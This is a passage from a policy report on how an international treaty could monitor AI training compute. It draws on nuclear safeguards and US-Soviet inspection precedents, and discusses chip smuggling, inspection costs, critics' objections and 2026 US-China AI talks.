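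This approach misses chips that companies have already sold. If the opening search failed to find only 1 percent of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would remain outside the system. They could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two weeks.

Epoch AI estimates in a September 2026 report that NVIDIA alone will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole earlier count. A treaty that began tracking in 2027 instead of 2026 would therefore start with more than twice as much untracked computing capacity.

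### Where smuggled chips leave the records

Chips can be smuggled in large numbers when nobody tracks them after the sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. That is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and enough for about 200 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

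The researchers reached the estimate in two ways. They added up reported cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. They also estimated how many chips dealers were selling inside China, which gave about 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling is detected. The researchers assumed about 25 percent, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

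Two cases account for most of the reported chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company. Fortune (2026) reported that he has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI estimates that those servers are equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, although the indictment explicitly mentions only $510 million worth reaching China.

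The other case resembles a nuclear material balance that does not add up. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA's checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, but the difference of about 50,000 does not prove that the chips went there.

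Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found the data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia.

This smuggling happened without the tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten propose, so it does not show that tracking would fail. A verifier who could check serial numbers regularly might have noticed the Megaspeed gap much earlier. But for chips already smuggled, the manufacturer's records may list the wrong company in the wrong country. In a treaty's opening search, verifiers would have to find those chips some other way or rely on China to declare them.

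### A second supply chain in China

Chinese chips made entirely in Chinese factories would not pass through TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 NVIDIA H100s, less than 4 percent of NVIDIA's output.

That share is small in a commercial race but large for a treaty. Chips with that much capacity could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little over three days if they trained as efficiently as H100s. In practice they would be slower, because Huawei's software is less mature and about half of this year's chips are a version with slower memory, designed mainly for processing prompts.

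Huawei still depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. A verifier would therefore need to track processors and memory before anyone assembled them into a finished chip.

Memory is also the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028. China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, but its factories can already make less advanced AI chips without them.

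Chinese production is concentrated too. SMIC is the country's leading chip manufacturer, and CXMT is its largest memory maker. A verifier could monitor their factories along with those of TSMC and the three foreign memory companies and still have far fewer places to watch than if it searched for data centers. But it would need access to the factories in China, and monitoring TSMC and ASML could not replace that access if China refused it.

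## Who would have to accept monitoring, and does the nuclear bargain fit them?

A treaty on AI compute would need inspectors and instruments inside American data centers and Chinese chip factories, and both governments would have to agree to them. Most countries accepted nuclear inspectors as part of a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. But that bargain requires very little of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI. The treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles are a closer precedent.

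### What states got in return for inspections

The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to build nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises these members access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate on disarmament. Krawec suggests looking for an AI counterpart to the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Programme, which gives states technology, material and training as long as they meet their safeguards obligations. An AI treaty might, for example, offer chips to states that accept monitoring.

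The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. They volunteered their commercial nuclear plants because, as Baker recounts, other states feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Each of the five decides which plants to offer, and none has to offer its weapons program.

If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, most of the world's compute would be exempt from mandatory monitoring. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) puts the American and Chinese share at more than two-thirds. Epoch AI's newer ownership figures put it above 75 percent, which would leave less than a quarter subject to mandatory monitoring, plus any American-owned data centers in other countries. The two governments could volunteer some commercial data centers and leave out military ones and those that train the largest models, though these are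 the sites a rival would most want to monitor.

If the United States and China first agreed on limits for themselves, a similar bargain might still persuade other countries to accept those limits too. Almost all the states that had no nuclear weapons in 1968 joined the NPT and never built any.

### Rivals that inspected each other

Washington and Moscow signed three treaties with extensive inspections. The INF Treaty (1987) banned a class of land-based missiles, while START I (1991) and New START (2010) limited long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries carried out the inspections themselves, without the IAEA. Each reported the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked the report with satellites and a fixed quota of visits. Both accepted the same duties, unlike the two groups of states in the NPT.

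At three missile assembly plants, monitors from the other country lived nearby and watched the fence and gates around the clock, without entering the plant. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, where the monitors could measure, weigh or X-ray it. Baker suggests similar monitoring at chip factories. It would be less useful at a data center, where someone can send a trained model out over a network.

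The three treaties have a good record. Baker found only one accusation of a serious secret violation, which came in 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect. The United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile the treaty banned, and the United States later withdrew from it. None of the three treaties is in force today, but they show that rivals can inspect each other for decades.

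START I let either country suspend almost all inspections while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. Inspectors could recount the missiles afterwards. A similar clause would be dangerous in an AI treaty, because a large data center could complete a forbidden training run during a month's suspension, and recounting the chips would not reveal it.

The balance of power is different too. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that some nuclear agreements rested on parity, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. But American companies own more than ten times as much AI compute as Chinese companies. If the leader expects its advantage to last, it has little reason to let a rival monitor it.

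Daley therefore considers an agreement that gives warning instead of limiting what either country can build. The United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and allow monitoring of it. Data center operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run office would compare them with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. This would appeal to both governments only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent and both feared being surprised. Daley assumes this shared interest without trying to show that it exists.

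Even with a shared interest, the two sides would have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley explains that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two countries could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face similar choices, such as whether a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run is enough.

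### What inspections would cost the owners

Companies own most AI data centers and often rent the chips to many customers by the hour. Klyman and Piliero cite a count in which companies built 51 of the notable AI models from 2023 and governments built two. So governments would sign the treaty, but companies would bear most of the disruption. Nuclear monitoring offers a precedent, since states already require nuclear plant operators to keep records and admit inspectors.

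Nuclear inspections are disruptive as well. A full inventory at a large plant can occupy as many as ten inspectors for one to two weeks, and the plant usually has to stop work. Baker assumes that the average nuclear energy facility loses two days of production a year. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4 percent of gross world product, so the loss is:

*0.4% × 2 ÷ 365 = 0.002% of gross world product*

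For AI, Baker starts with a violation that needs 10,000 chips for a year. To have a 90 percent chance of catching it, inspectors would have to check 0.023 percent of all chips each year. If each check takes 100 chips out of use for a day, the loss is:

*0.023% × 100 ÷ 365 = 0.006% of computing capacity*

Baker treats the cost as 0.006 percent of gross world product, as if AI chips produced everything in the world economy. Even on that very unfavorable assumption, it is only three times the nuclear cost.

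The growth in data centers since 2023 does not change this result, because the share of chips that inspectors must check depends on the size of a violation, not on the total number of chips. The treaty's threshold matters much more. The table applies the method to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents counted earlier and again spreads the price of a chip over five years, so an idle chip costs $6,200 a year.

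| Training threshold (FLOP) | Random checks a year | Share of AI computing capacity lost | Value of the idle chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 5,900 | 0.008% | $10 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 59,000 | 0.08% | $100 million |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 590,000 | 0.8% | $1 billion |

The nuclear loss of 0.002 percent is about $2 billion a year in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. The values in the table cover only the price of the chips, and lost sales at data centers would be higher. Still, random checks look affordable even at the strictest threshold.

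Growth in computing capacity does increase the number of inspectors needed. Baker allowed for up to 580,000 checks a year. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would require that many checks after about four years, while a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would already require them today.

The number of sites is growing too. Baker cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers and one analyst's claim that the number had doubled in five years. At that rate, there would be at most about 1,600 by the end of 2026. Visiting each one yearly would still be manageable, but visiting monthly would mean about 19,000 visits a year.

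Continuous monitoring could cost owners far more than inspections would. At a site with 100,000 chips, the random checks for a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would idle about $50,000 worth of chip time a year. If pausing for Shavit's snapshots took 4 percent of the site's time, as estimated earlier, it would cost about $25 million a year. Baker leaves such costs out when comparing AI monitoring with nuclear safeguards, and says the total costs would be similar only if the monitoring hardware is cheap.

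### Objections about monitoring

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that verification methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI, because nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mostly software. This is convincing for finished models, which people can copy freely. It is less convincing for training, which needs physical chips, and the experiments of 2026 show that sensors can often detect training in progress.

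Horowitz and Kahn focus on supply in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear system as essentially "an export cartel", which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They accept that a few companies dominate chip production but expect this to be temporary, and they point to smuggling and better algorithms as ways around that dominance.

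So far, the suppliers' control has held fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips and Huawei's own chips are each still a small fraction of the total. Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because no one can stop them at a border. But monitoring does not always depend on keeping a technology scarce. The IAEA safeguards large amounts of nuclear material in countries that are entitled to have it.

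Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually. That makes it hard to define a significant quantity of compute. It also makes monitoring easier in one way, because a small violation that goes undetected brings only a small advantage. They acknowledge that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting lead. If it did, failing to detect a single training run could be as serious as failing to detect a bomb.

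Brundage supports an "IAEA for AI" but expects that inspectors would be unable to verify some facts. Inspectors in Iran could measure enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether the government had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, an AI inspector might know how large a training run was but not whether the company had switched off a safety feature that slowed its work. Inspectors may also have little time to react. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, while Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or even seconds.

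### Objections about politics

Better sensors would not answer the political objections, one of which is that states do not agree on the danger. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do, but in 2023 Afina and Lewis found no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) sees more reason for concern but agrees that experts were still debating whether and when such threats might appear.

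Enforcement is another problem, because the IAEA can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish anyone. Wasil gives the example of Syria. In 2021, the international chemical weapons watchdog found Syria in violation and suspended some of its rights, but Syria's ally Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council. The United States and China also have vetoes there, so either could block action against itself.

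Governments also change their minds. Iran accepted extensive inspections under the 2015 deal, and the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Wasil still considers verification valuable because it gives states reliable information to act on. He also argues that an AI agreement could be useful even if it lasted only long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems.

Brundage makes a similar point about the attacks on Iran, which went ahead even though hardly anyone disputed the agency's main findings. But rivals do share some interests, since few people anywhere want an AI system to escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. If a trusted agency could confirm that every large developer met basic safety standards, each country would have less reason to cut corners for fear that others were doing so.

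The critics prefer other kinds of institutions. Afina and Lewis suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration for AI products and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. Horowitz and Kahn favor standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies could make openly sold products safer, but they are not designed to catch a government training a forbidden model in secret.

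### Which IAEA tools could be copied soonest?

Krawec rated AI versions of 24 IAEA tools by how complex they would be, whether they would need international cooperation, who would be willing to run them and how soon they could start.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information about nuclear programs | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
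| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's legal duties | Companies publish summaries of compute use, incidents and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemized list of nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data center | Low |

The ratings depend more on consent than on technology. Independent researchers could build the database without permission from any government or company. The IAEA's version searches the web for nuclear keywords and updates twice a day. Analysts check the entries and correct the labels, each spending between five minutes and an hour a day.

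Leading developers already publish voluntary reports called system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and Krawec thinks the threat of new laws could persuade them to disclose more. The hardware list is simple to write, but no body can demand it yet. Until one can, a verifier has no declared number of chips to check.

Krawec also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of comparing what states report with what inspectors find and what other sources show. An early AI version could compare companies' published compute figures with satellite images and sales records. It might expose a careless false statement, but not a hidden run on declared chips.

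### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They have not announced any way to verify limits on AI.

In September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. The US and China would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost the same wording from China's State Council, which kept the term AI. Neither government's wording on AI mentions inspections, chip declarations or monitoring. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to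 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. That account does not mention verification. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

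The most specific commitment came the next day, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Nuclear-style monitoring could do little to verify the commitment, because chip counts and power meters cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

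The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. China might be reluctant to give a complete list of its chips to the country trying to restrict its supply, especially if some were smuggled.

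The incident channel could still become a first step toward monitoring. Klyman and Piliero point to the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires each navy to warn the other of dangerous maneuvers, and suggest similar notices for AI incidents or the start of large training runs. These notices would not require inspectors, and each country could check them against the satellite images and other intelligence it already collects. But moving from talking to inspecting can be slow. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, and American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile bases until 1988.
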